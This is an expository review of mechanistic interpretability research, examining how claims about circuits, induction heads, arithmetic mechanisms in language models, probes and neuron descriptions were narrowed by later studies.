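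The 87% is the score for one reasonable set of choices, and none of these results shows that it was a mistake. Miller and colleagues argue that other choices might have led Wang and colleagues to a different circuit. Miller and colleagues also found similar sensitivity to such choices in a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions and in one that recalls which sport an athlete plays.

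They argue that the ablation partly defines the task. They demonstrate this on tiny transformers compiled from written code, so the true algorithm is known. One of these models computes, at each position in a text, what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only each character's position. Replacing that connection's activation with its activation from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input, so the connection can be left out of the circuit. Replacing the activation with zeros removes the position information and makes the model fail, so the connection has to be in the circuit.

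Both circuits are correct answers to slightly different questions. An earlier evaluation compared three automatic circuit-finding methods with the circuit required under zero ablation, although the methods used patching or an approximation of it. None of them fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for the methods and the reference circuit, all three methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

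For the indirect-object task, researchers must choose whether the circuit should include the components that make the model produce a name at all. Ablating with zeros includes them, while ablating with averages over similar sentences leaves them out, because every such sentence calls for a name. Some of the disagreement between circuits therefore disappears once researchers say which behavior they want the circuit to explain. This choice doesn't explain the backup heads, which appeared without any change in the ablation method.

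### Other prompts

A circuit's score also varies across prompts within the same task. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit consistently recovered more of the logit difference when the subject's name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John", than when it came second. Among individual prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few scores ran to tens of thousands of percent. The formula probably accounts for some of those extremes, since it divides by the full model's logit difference and gives huge values when that is close to zero. It is a weaker explanation for the wide middle range. The circuit matches the model on average because prompts on which it overshoots offset prompts on which it falls short, but it does not match the model on many individual prompts.

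Wang and colleagues had also tested altered prompts, for a different purpose. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence that mentions the indirect object again, such as "Mary had a good day", between the opening words and the sentence about John's gift. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

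This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting duplicates, because the prediction could easily have failed. It is weaker evidence for the particular 26 heads. Wang and colleagues concede that people could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand how the model processes these prompts. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which cannot happen in the original sentences.

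### Counting every explanation in a small network

GPT-2 small is too large for anyone to list every circuit that would pass a test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore used networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

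Méloux and colleagues tried both of the field's main ways of finding an explanation. One is to find a circuit first and then work out what its parts do. Using this approach, they checked every possible sub-network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to label every neuron in each circuit with a logic gate (such as AND or OR) that matched its activations. They found an average of 535.8 consistent labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

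The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. To test whether a group of neurons performs a step of an algorithm, researchers change the result of that step, make the corresponding change to the neurons, and see whether the algorithm and the network still give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network with perfect agreement, including at least one for each algorithm.

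When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the search skipped the larger circuits to save time. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one valid match to an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

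They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and examined its last few layers, which again had three neurons each. Those layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can continue through any of the 3,209, so the whole network has at least that many.

These counts overstate how many truly different explanations there are. Two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two, and Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two different groups of neurons as incompatible explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so a sub-network can easily get them all right. These objections apply less to the result for the two algorithms, which are different procedures for the same problem, like the Clock and the Pizza. A test that intervenes on the network's internal steps could not distinguish between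 them.

Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They prefer stricter criteria, under which an explanation must cover all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving any component out. They accept that language models are very different from the networks they studied and may not have this problem, but argue that anyone who thinks it disappears in larger models has to show why.

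### Induction heads and in-context learning

Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, raise the question of uniqueness on a much larger scale. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that they might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. The proposal included looser versions of the operation, which match similar words as well as identical ones.

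In-context learning often means few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a handful of examples in the prompt. It also commonly has a broader meaning, that a model predicts the later words of a text better than the earlier ones because it has more context. Olsson and colleagues measured this broader kind by comparing a model's prediction error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th.

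Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, their measure of in-context learning improved abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never improved much. When they changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models improved too. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

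They had no ablations for their largest models and graded their evidence accordingly. The grades below are for small attention-only models, small models that also have MLP layers (blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers), and large models.

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
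| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues called the evidence preliminary and indirect. Their main worry was that other kinds of heads that combine information across layers might form at the same time, and that in models above some size those heads might account for more of the improvement than induction heads do.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested a rival of roughly this kind, called function vector heads. The activations of these heads encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt gave a model ten examples with the answers shuffled, which made the examples useless, and then replaced one head's activation with its average from prompts with correct examples. A head scored highly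 if this replacement made the right answer more likely.

In 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function vector heads barely overlapped, and in seven of the models they did not overlap at all. But each kind of head typically ranked above at least 90% of all heads on the measure for the other kind.

This correlation affects the results of ablations. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the strongest induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell by more than when they ablated random heads, as earlier studies had found. But when they spared the top function vector heads and ablated only the other induction heads, accuracy in models with over a billion parameters fell about as much as when they ablated random heads. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop. In the smallest model,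 the two kinds of head mattered about equally, but function vector heads mattered relatively more as the models grew.

The result was different on the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in error between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced this difference more than ablating function vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects shrank as the models grew. Much of the apparent contradiction between the two papers therefore comes from their using "in-context learning" to mean different things.

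In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, many function vector heads started out as induction heads. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. They also consider that some heads may perform both functions, but they point out that function vector heads with little induction behaviour were important too.

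The answer also depends on how induction heads are defined. Olsson and colleagues defined them by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reported heads in GPT-J that follow the induction pattern on few-shot prompts but not on random sequences, so they fall outside that definition.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a further kind of head, the concept induction head, which copies whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. They report that concept heads and token heads work independently. Concept heads do jobs such as translating a word, while token heads are vital for copying text that has no meaning. Ablating the token heads made models paraphrase passages that they would otherwise have copied word for word.

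Olsson and colleagues had found a related pattern but described it differently. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model attended to the matching words in translations of a sentence and met their definition of an induction head. However, it scored only 0.20 on their copying test, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied literally. The label "induction head" may already have covered more than one mechanism.

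Much of the original claim still stands. Induction heads exist in models of many sizes, and there is strong causal evidence that they account for most in-context learning in small attention-only models. They are also necessary for some tasks in larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on artificial token sequences, while ablating the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did much worse. The claim that induction heads are the main mechanism of few-shot learning in larger models has lost support. Olsson and colleagues never tested that claim directly, though their examples of translation and pattern matching encouraged readers to believe it. Whether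 induction heads account for most of the improvement on their own measure of in-context learning in large models is still open.

### Does it matter that a circuit is not unique?

Claims about features have narrowed in the same way. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the activations of chat models controls whether they refuse harmful requests, and later work found several such directions. Joshi and colleagues also use refusal to illustrate that changing how often a model refuses does not show that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism.

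One reply is that "the circuit" often just means the one researchers found. This fits the paper by Wang and colleagues well. They write "a Circuit" in the full title, use an example of two parallel circuits to show why one faithful circuit may not be the whole explanation, and list the tests their circuit failed. On this view, the backup heads and the smaller circuit do not contradict anything they claimed. The reply is fair to Wang and colleagues, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only a diagram of 26 heads and takes it for everything the model does with such sentences. Wang and colleagues were also aiming for more than a set of components sufficient for the task, since their completeness criterion requires every component the model uses.

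Another reply is that redundancy is itself a finding. Before researchers ablated the name movers, nobody had reason to expect that eight other heads would take over. This matters to anyone who hopes to remove an unwanted behaviour by deleting the circuit behind it, because the behaviour may survive unless they find every route that produces it. Predicting which sentences will confuse the model doesn't require finding every route. The prediction about repeated names came from the general procedure of discarding duplicates, and it would hold whichever heads carried out that procedure.

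Méloux and colleagues consider the more radical reply that an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps people predict or control the network. Defenders of one patching method took this position when critics argued that the method could activate pathways the network does not normally use. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) see more danger in rival explanations. Using the dispute over group operations as an example, they argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that people deciding whether to trust a system in medicine or finance cannot work with two credible accounts that contradict each other.

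Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics as a precedent for accepting several explanations. Its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but predict the same results in every experiment, so the choice between them has no practical consequences. Rival circuits are not always equivalent in this way. Circuits A and B in the invented example give the same answers while the model is intact, but they imply different results if someone deletes the heads in A. An experiment can therefore show whether the network contains one of them or both.

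## What is left of small-model findings when models grow?

Researchers found the modular addition algorithms in networks with one to four layers, and the indirect-object circuit in a model with 144 attention heads. Commercial models are far larger, and people care about small-model circuits mostly because of what they might reveal about the large ones.

A search for a small-model mechanism in a larger model can fall short in different ways. The larger model may lack the mechanism because it solves the task differently, or it may have the mechanism but rely on it for only part of the behaviour. The search may also be inconclusive, because the methods take too much compute to run at that size or give unclear results. An inconclusive search can easily be mistaken for evidence that the mechanism is absent, so it matters how thorough the search was.

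### Addition in ordinary language models

The toy networks were trained only on sums, whereas language models learn addition from general text, and the numbers they add don't wrap around. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the toy networks' waves in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

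They did find waves. In GPT-J, the activations for numbers have components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, which makes sense in base 10, where the last digit repeats every ten numbers and evenness every two. Another component rises steadily with the number. A circle drawn out along a line is a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark describe each number as a point on a generalised helix, with one line and four circles:

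helix(a) = C·[a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

The periods T₁ to T₄ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. Nine values represent an activation of 4,096 numbers.

On this account, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles on each circle. For example, in 36 + 59, each step of 1 on the circle with period 10 is 36 degrees, so 36 lies at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. The sum is 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of numbers that end in 5. On the circle with period 100, each step of 1 is 3.6 degrees, and the two angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

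To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with the first number changed, then patched in the fitted helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the whole original activation and 3.09 for a polynomial curve. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. Removing the helix from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation, which is strong evidence that the model needs the helix to add. But for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than a general-purpose statistical summary of the activations, so the model's number representations probably contain more than the helix.

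Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two numbers to the end of the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. GPT-J completed 80% of the prompts using only 1% of the neurons, with the rest fixed at their averages. Replacing the values of that 1% with fitted waves kept about 75% of the performance.

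Kantamneni and Tegmark call this procedure the Clock, but they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into the helix of the sum. They suspect that the model uses the angle-addition formulas, but the Pizza algorithm would also produce waves in a + b. As in the toy networks, the evidence therefore supports only the broad claim that the model combines waves. They also accept that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use together. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for the sum had less effect than in the other two models.

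Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and reached a different conclusion. They used activation patching to find a circuit for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama3-8B, the circuit's faithfulness averaged 96% on problems the model gets right. About 200 neurons in each later layer, roughly 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough to keep faithfulness high.

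Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, these include the right answer, 158. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single rule determines the answer, but many of them add to the right number's score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

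Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons into types by comparing the sums that activate a neuron with the sums a rule predicts, and counted a match when the overlap exceeded 60%. This classified 91% of the most important neurons. Deleting all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the sums its rule covers by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other sums by less. Deleting the neurons whose rules apply to a particular sum also did much more damage than deleting equally many neurons whose rules do not. These experiments show that the rules matter for the answers, but they are weaker evidence that the rules are the right units, because Nikankin and colleagues chose the types by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that people may impose their own categories on a model.

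In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied the same 10,000 sums in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, by tracing how features influence one another on a single prompt. For 36 + 59, some features give a rough estimate of the answer, near 92. Others handle the last digits. One of these responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the two pathways give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

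The last-digit feature also works outside plain sums. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the publication year, 1995, by adding the last digits of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's founding. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

| Account | Models | Method | How much it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix and Clock | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Fit waves to activations and patch them in | In GPT-J, waves fitted to 1% of neurons give about 75% of the performance of the real values |
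| Bag of heuristics | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B | Find a circuit by patching, then sort its neurons by rule | In Llama3-8B, 96% faithfulness, with 91% of the top neurons matched to a rule |
| Rough size and last digit | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Trace features on single prompts, then alter them | One prompt at a time, so no comparable figure for the whole task |

The percentages measure different things, so they do not show which account is better.

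### Where the accounts conflict

Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neuron. If a neuron's input is a wave in a + b with period 10, and the neuron fires only near the peaks, it will fire for sums that end in a particular digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark would fit a wave to this neuron, and Nikankin and colleagues would describe it with a rule about last digits. The Anthropic researchers noted that some of their features resemble the neurons Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted, but they also found important features that the waves do not describe, such as one for numbers that start with 95. Nikankin and colleagues also consider waves only a partial view.

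The accounts differ more seriously on whether the parts form a single procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an ordered sequence that builds the sum and then reads it out, while Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules. The models' errors might help decide between them. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct with 50 incorrect answers. On average, more rules applied to the incorrect ones, but these rules pushed the right answer less strongly. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that all three of their models do worse on larger numbers. Turning a circle is no harder for large numbers than for small ones, so a perfect Clock would not have this weakness. But 95 and 195 sit at the same point on all four circles, since every period divides 100, so a model would need the line or some other information to tell them apart. Noise in that information could produce more errors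 on large sums without any change of algorithm.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* offers the most direct comparison with the toy networks because its sums wrap around. Llama-3.1-8B adds hours, days or months by computing the ordinary sum with its base-10 waves and then converting the result, so five hours after 10 o'clock first becomes 15 and then 3. A set of 28 neurons writes to the waves involved. The model uses the same kind of wave as the toy networks, but it seems to lack their mechanism, which adds in one step on a circle of the right length. The finding covers one model and three kinds of cycle.

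Factors other than size could also explain this. The toy networks were trained only on sums, and models divide numbers into tokens in different ways. Gemma-2-9B, for example, reads each digit separately, so it needs some way to combine them. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of multi-digit addition in LLaMA-3-8B, cites earlier work that found, in 7-billion-parameter models, attention heads that pass on carries and layers that add the columns before handling the carries. Nikankin and colleagues come closest to testing size alone. They compare Llama3-8B with Llama3-70B and report similar results for both, but their comparison doesn't cover the much larger step from a one-layer network to an 8-billion-parameter model.

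### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested whether the methods themselves work on large models. They studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads, answers multiple-choice questions. To do this, the model has to work out the right answer and then produce the letter, A to D, beside it.

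The smaller Chinchilla models can't answer multiple-choice questions by letter, so nobody could have found the mechanism for doing so by studying them. On a standard set of questions, the full model chose the right letter 68% of the time, while the versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters did so 25% and 26% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When Lieberum and colleagues scored the text of the answers instead of the letters, the 7-billion version reached 32%, which suggests that it has some of the knowledge but can't match an answer to its letter.

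The methods for locating components carried over well. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each component adds directly to the correct letter's score and found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supply 80% of the total positive contribution. Patching these 45 from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance on six topics that it handles particularly well.

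An explanation that had worked in small models did not carry over. When the model answers a multiple-choice question, "content gatherer" heads first move information from the correct answer's text to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads then use that information to attend to the matching letter and copy it. An induction-like mechanism would instead attach each letter to the text of its answer and read the letter off the correct text, much as an induction head retrieves the token after a match.

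Lieberum and colleagues also asked what information the correct letter heads use. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position, and copies information from the positions that match best. They compressed the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions with no loss of performance. The keys for the four letters formed the corners of a tetrahedron. They hypothesized that the dimensions represent a letter's place in the list, such as "second item", in which case the heads should work equally well with other labels.

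Replacing the line breaks between answers in the prompts with periods or semicolons, or deleting the introductory sentence, made no significant difference. When random capital letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss, a measure of the model's error. Their queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before, but less strongly. The compressed heads' three dimensions therefore carry some general information about list position and some that is specific to A, B, C and D.

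With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing. This result is harder to interpret, because Chinchilla did badly on these prompts even without intervention, and Lieberum and colleagues had to reword them to get a usable answer. The heads may represent only letters, or the model may not have learned to answer in this format.

The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects when patched, and Lieberum and colleagues have no satisfying explanation for the difference. They treated each MLP layer as a single unit and did not validate every part of their circuit. Their results support the claim that researchers can find important components in a model of this size, but the description of what those components do holds only partly when the labels change.

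### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders also began with a small model. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used one to split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, many of them easy to interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. The method still produced interpretable features that researchers could use to steer the model, but the dictionaries were incomplete. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

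In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted features from larger sparse autoencoders into smaller ones. Some added information that the smaller autoencoder had missed, while others were finer versions of features it already had. Which features researchers find therefore depends partly on the autoencoder size they choose. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers built on these features had no consistent advantage over simple probes. The claim that sparse autoencoders find interpretable features in large models has held up better than the claim that they find the model's own basic units.

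### Circuits that stayed the same across sizes

The strongest evidence that small-model findings do carry over comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies the Pythia models, which share their training data and have saved copies from 154 points in training. It covers the indirect-object task and three others: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, completing a range of years with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. At each point, for models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, an automatic method searched for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance.

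Models of different sizes learned each task after training on similar amounts of text, with a few exceptions. The heads responsible for the tasks also appeared at similar times. The name mover heads of the indirect-object circuit emerged after about 2 to 8 billion tokens. Individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, while other heads took over the role.

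Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the procedure stayed the same despite these changes. They worked out the indirect-object circuit in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model and divided it into three steps. For each step, they ablated the heads responsible and measured the damage as a share of the damage from ablating everything that could affect the step. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. The shares stayed stable through training and were also high in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

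The 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate token heads, although the larger ones did. Heads that lower the score of a repeated name work against the right answer in GPT-2 small, but in the Pythia models they help it by suppressing the wrong name. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and number of circuit components ranging from 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks. A circuit diagram that is readable for a small model may therefore become unwieldy for a large one, even if both use the same procedure.

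The result covers a narrow range of cases. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can do, for which a small-model mechanism was most likely to survive. This excluded the ability that Lieberum and colleagues studied, which appears only in a large model. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more ways to solve them, may show different trends. They also studied a single family of models, which might resemble one another because they learned from the same text. They tested the behaviour of models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters but did not search for circuits in them because of the computing cost. A high share for each known step also does not rule out a second route to the same answer.

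### What it means for a finding to carry over

Whether these results count as agreement between models depends on what has to match. Function is the minimum among the kinds of correspondence that Trott lists, since two models share a mechanism only if each has components that do the same job. It is a more specific claim that these components also sit halfway through the layers of every model, or form after two billion training tokens, and that claim can be false even if the one about function is true.

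In the Pythia models, the indirect-object circuit matches across sizes in its function, the order of its steps and roughly its timing, but the exact heads involved differ. For addition, models' representations of numbers match, but the evidence that they share a procedure is weak. Trott considers induction heads promising because they match in several respects, including their relation to the previous token heads that supply their input.

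A model's size can also affect how a mechanism forms. In the Pythia models that Trott studied, 1-back attention developed slightly earlier in the larger models, rose more steeply and peaked higher. Its development had an average correlation of 0.99 between copies of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models also resembled one another more than smaller ones did. This is weak support for the idea that models become more alike as they grow, because the largest had 410 million parameters and 1-back attention is one of the simplest behaviours a head can have.

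Trott suggests that mechanisms are more likely to recur if they operate directly on tokens and help predict the next token, which is what models are trained to do. Looking back one token and finding an earlier repetition both fit that description. Adding numbers and matching answers to letters fit it less well, since they are tasks that people defined.

Trott argues that the question of generality would remain even if automatic tools could find the circuits in each new model, because people would still need a theory to say how those circuits resemble one another. Interpretability could instead aim only to describe individual models. That is reasonable for a model that many people use, but it gives up the main reason for studying small models, and researchers would have to repeat the work for every important model.

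## When did causal claims turn out to rest on weaker evidence?

A claim about one model and one type of prompt can still be narrowed if its causal wording is stronger than its evidence. Researchers have sometimes found a correlation inside a network and then written that a component "represents", "detects" or "uses" something. In other cases they intervened on the network and changed its output, but concluded more about its normal workings than the change could show. Correlation is the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, and intervention is the next.

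### Can a probe learn the task by itself?

In the late 2010s, researchers trained many probes on the activations of language models and found that the probes could identify grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun, with high accuracy. This seemed to show that the models had learned grammar, but a probe is itself trained, and it may have learned the task from its own training examples.

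Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in all sentences, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which tag belongs to which word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

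A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe's accuracy on the real tags therefore reveals little about ELMo, because it did nearly as well on meaningless ones. On another task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, the same type of probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

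Comparing layers by accuracy alone could also mislead researchers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make words easier to identify, which lets a probe look up the tag it has memorised for each one.

The weaker claim, that a probe can predict parts of speech from ELMo's activations, was still supported. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the probe's hidden layer to 10 units, it still got 97.2% of the real tags right, but only 80.6% of the random ones.

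Other researchers have criticised the control tasks themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents them as the baseline for probes, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that they are unlike natural language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.48% of random tags right, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot contain the information needed to predict random labels. They often contain it, because the word alone determines its random tag.

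Researchers now often make probes without training a classifier. They subtract the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set and use the resulting direction as the probe. Such a probe has little capacity to memorise, so *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares its probes with random directions as well as with shuffled labels.

### Does the network use what a probe finds?

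Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a network uses the information by removing it. They used BERT, a Google language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, deleted the directions it relied on from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations of its last layer.

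Deleting any large set of directions does some damage, so they also deleted equal numbers of random directions. The table shows four of the six properties they tested.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words predicted correctly before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
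| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical dependency (41 types) | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could detect whether a word starts a phrase with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet removing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. By contrast, removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with importance for word prediction. Six properties are a small sample for a correlation, but the phrase result alone shows that a network does not necessarily use information that a probe can read.

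The dependency result is much weaker evidence. The procedure deleted 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations, and deleting 738 random ones was nearly as harmful. When Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct dependency labels after the deletion and retrained its final step, accuracy only recovered to 73.8%, so the deletion had removed other information as well.

The experiment also doesn't show that BERT ignores phrase boundaries, because it removed only information that a linear probe can read, and only at the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the network may use phrase boundaries earlier. In the table's experiments, BERT could also see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, deleting phrase-start information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.5%.

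### Do written descriptions explain what a neuron does?

Another common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and describe what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with several collections of text and found that different collections could suggest different concepts for the same neuron. For example, a hypothetical neuron that responds to both dates and drug doses would look like a date neuron in history articles and a dose neuron in medical notes.

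In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the process. GPT-4 received passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what activates it. GPT-4 then used only the description to guess the neuron's activations on other passages. The score measured how closely the guesses matched the real values. The researchers did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and more than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

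This is evidence of association, because a good score shows that a description predicts when the neuron activates, but not what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output. Joshi and colleagues list the work among studies that describe associational evidence in causal language, although Bills and colleagues acknowledged that their descriptions capture only correlations on a particular set of texts.

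Huang, Geiger and colleagues then tested these descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They checked whether each neuron activates on all the texts that fit its description and on no others. They also intervened on neurons to see whether the model's behaviour changed as it should if the neurons carried the described concepts. Even the descriptions that GPT-4 scored highest had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts in question.

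The scores still measure how well a description predicts activations on similar texts, which can help researchers sort through hundreds of thousands of neurons. The lack of a causal effect may mean that a description is wrong, or that the network spreads the concept over many neurons, so changing a single one would do little even if its description were accurate.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

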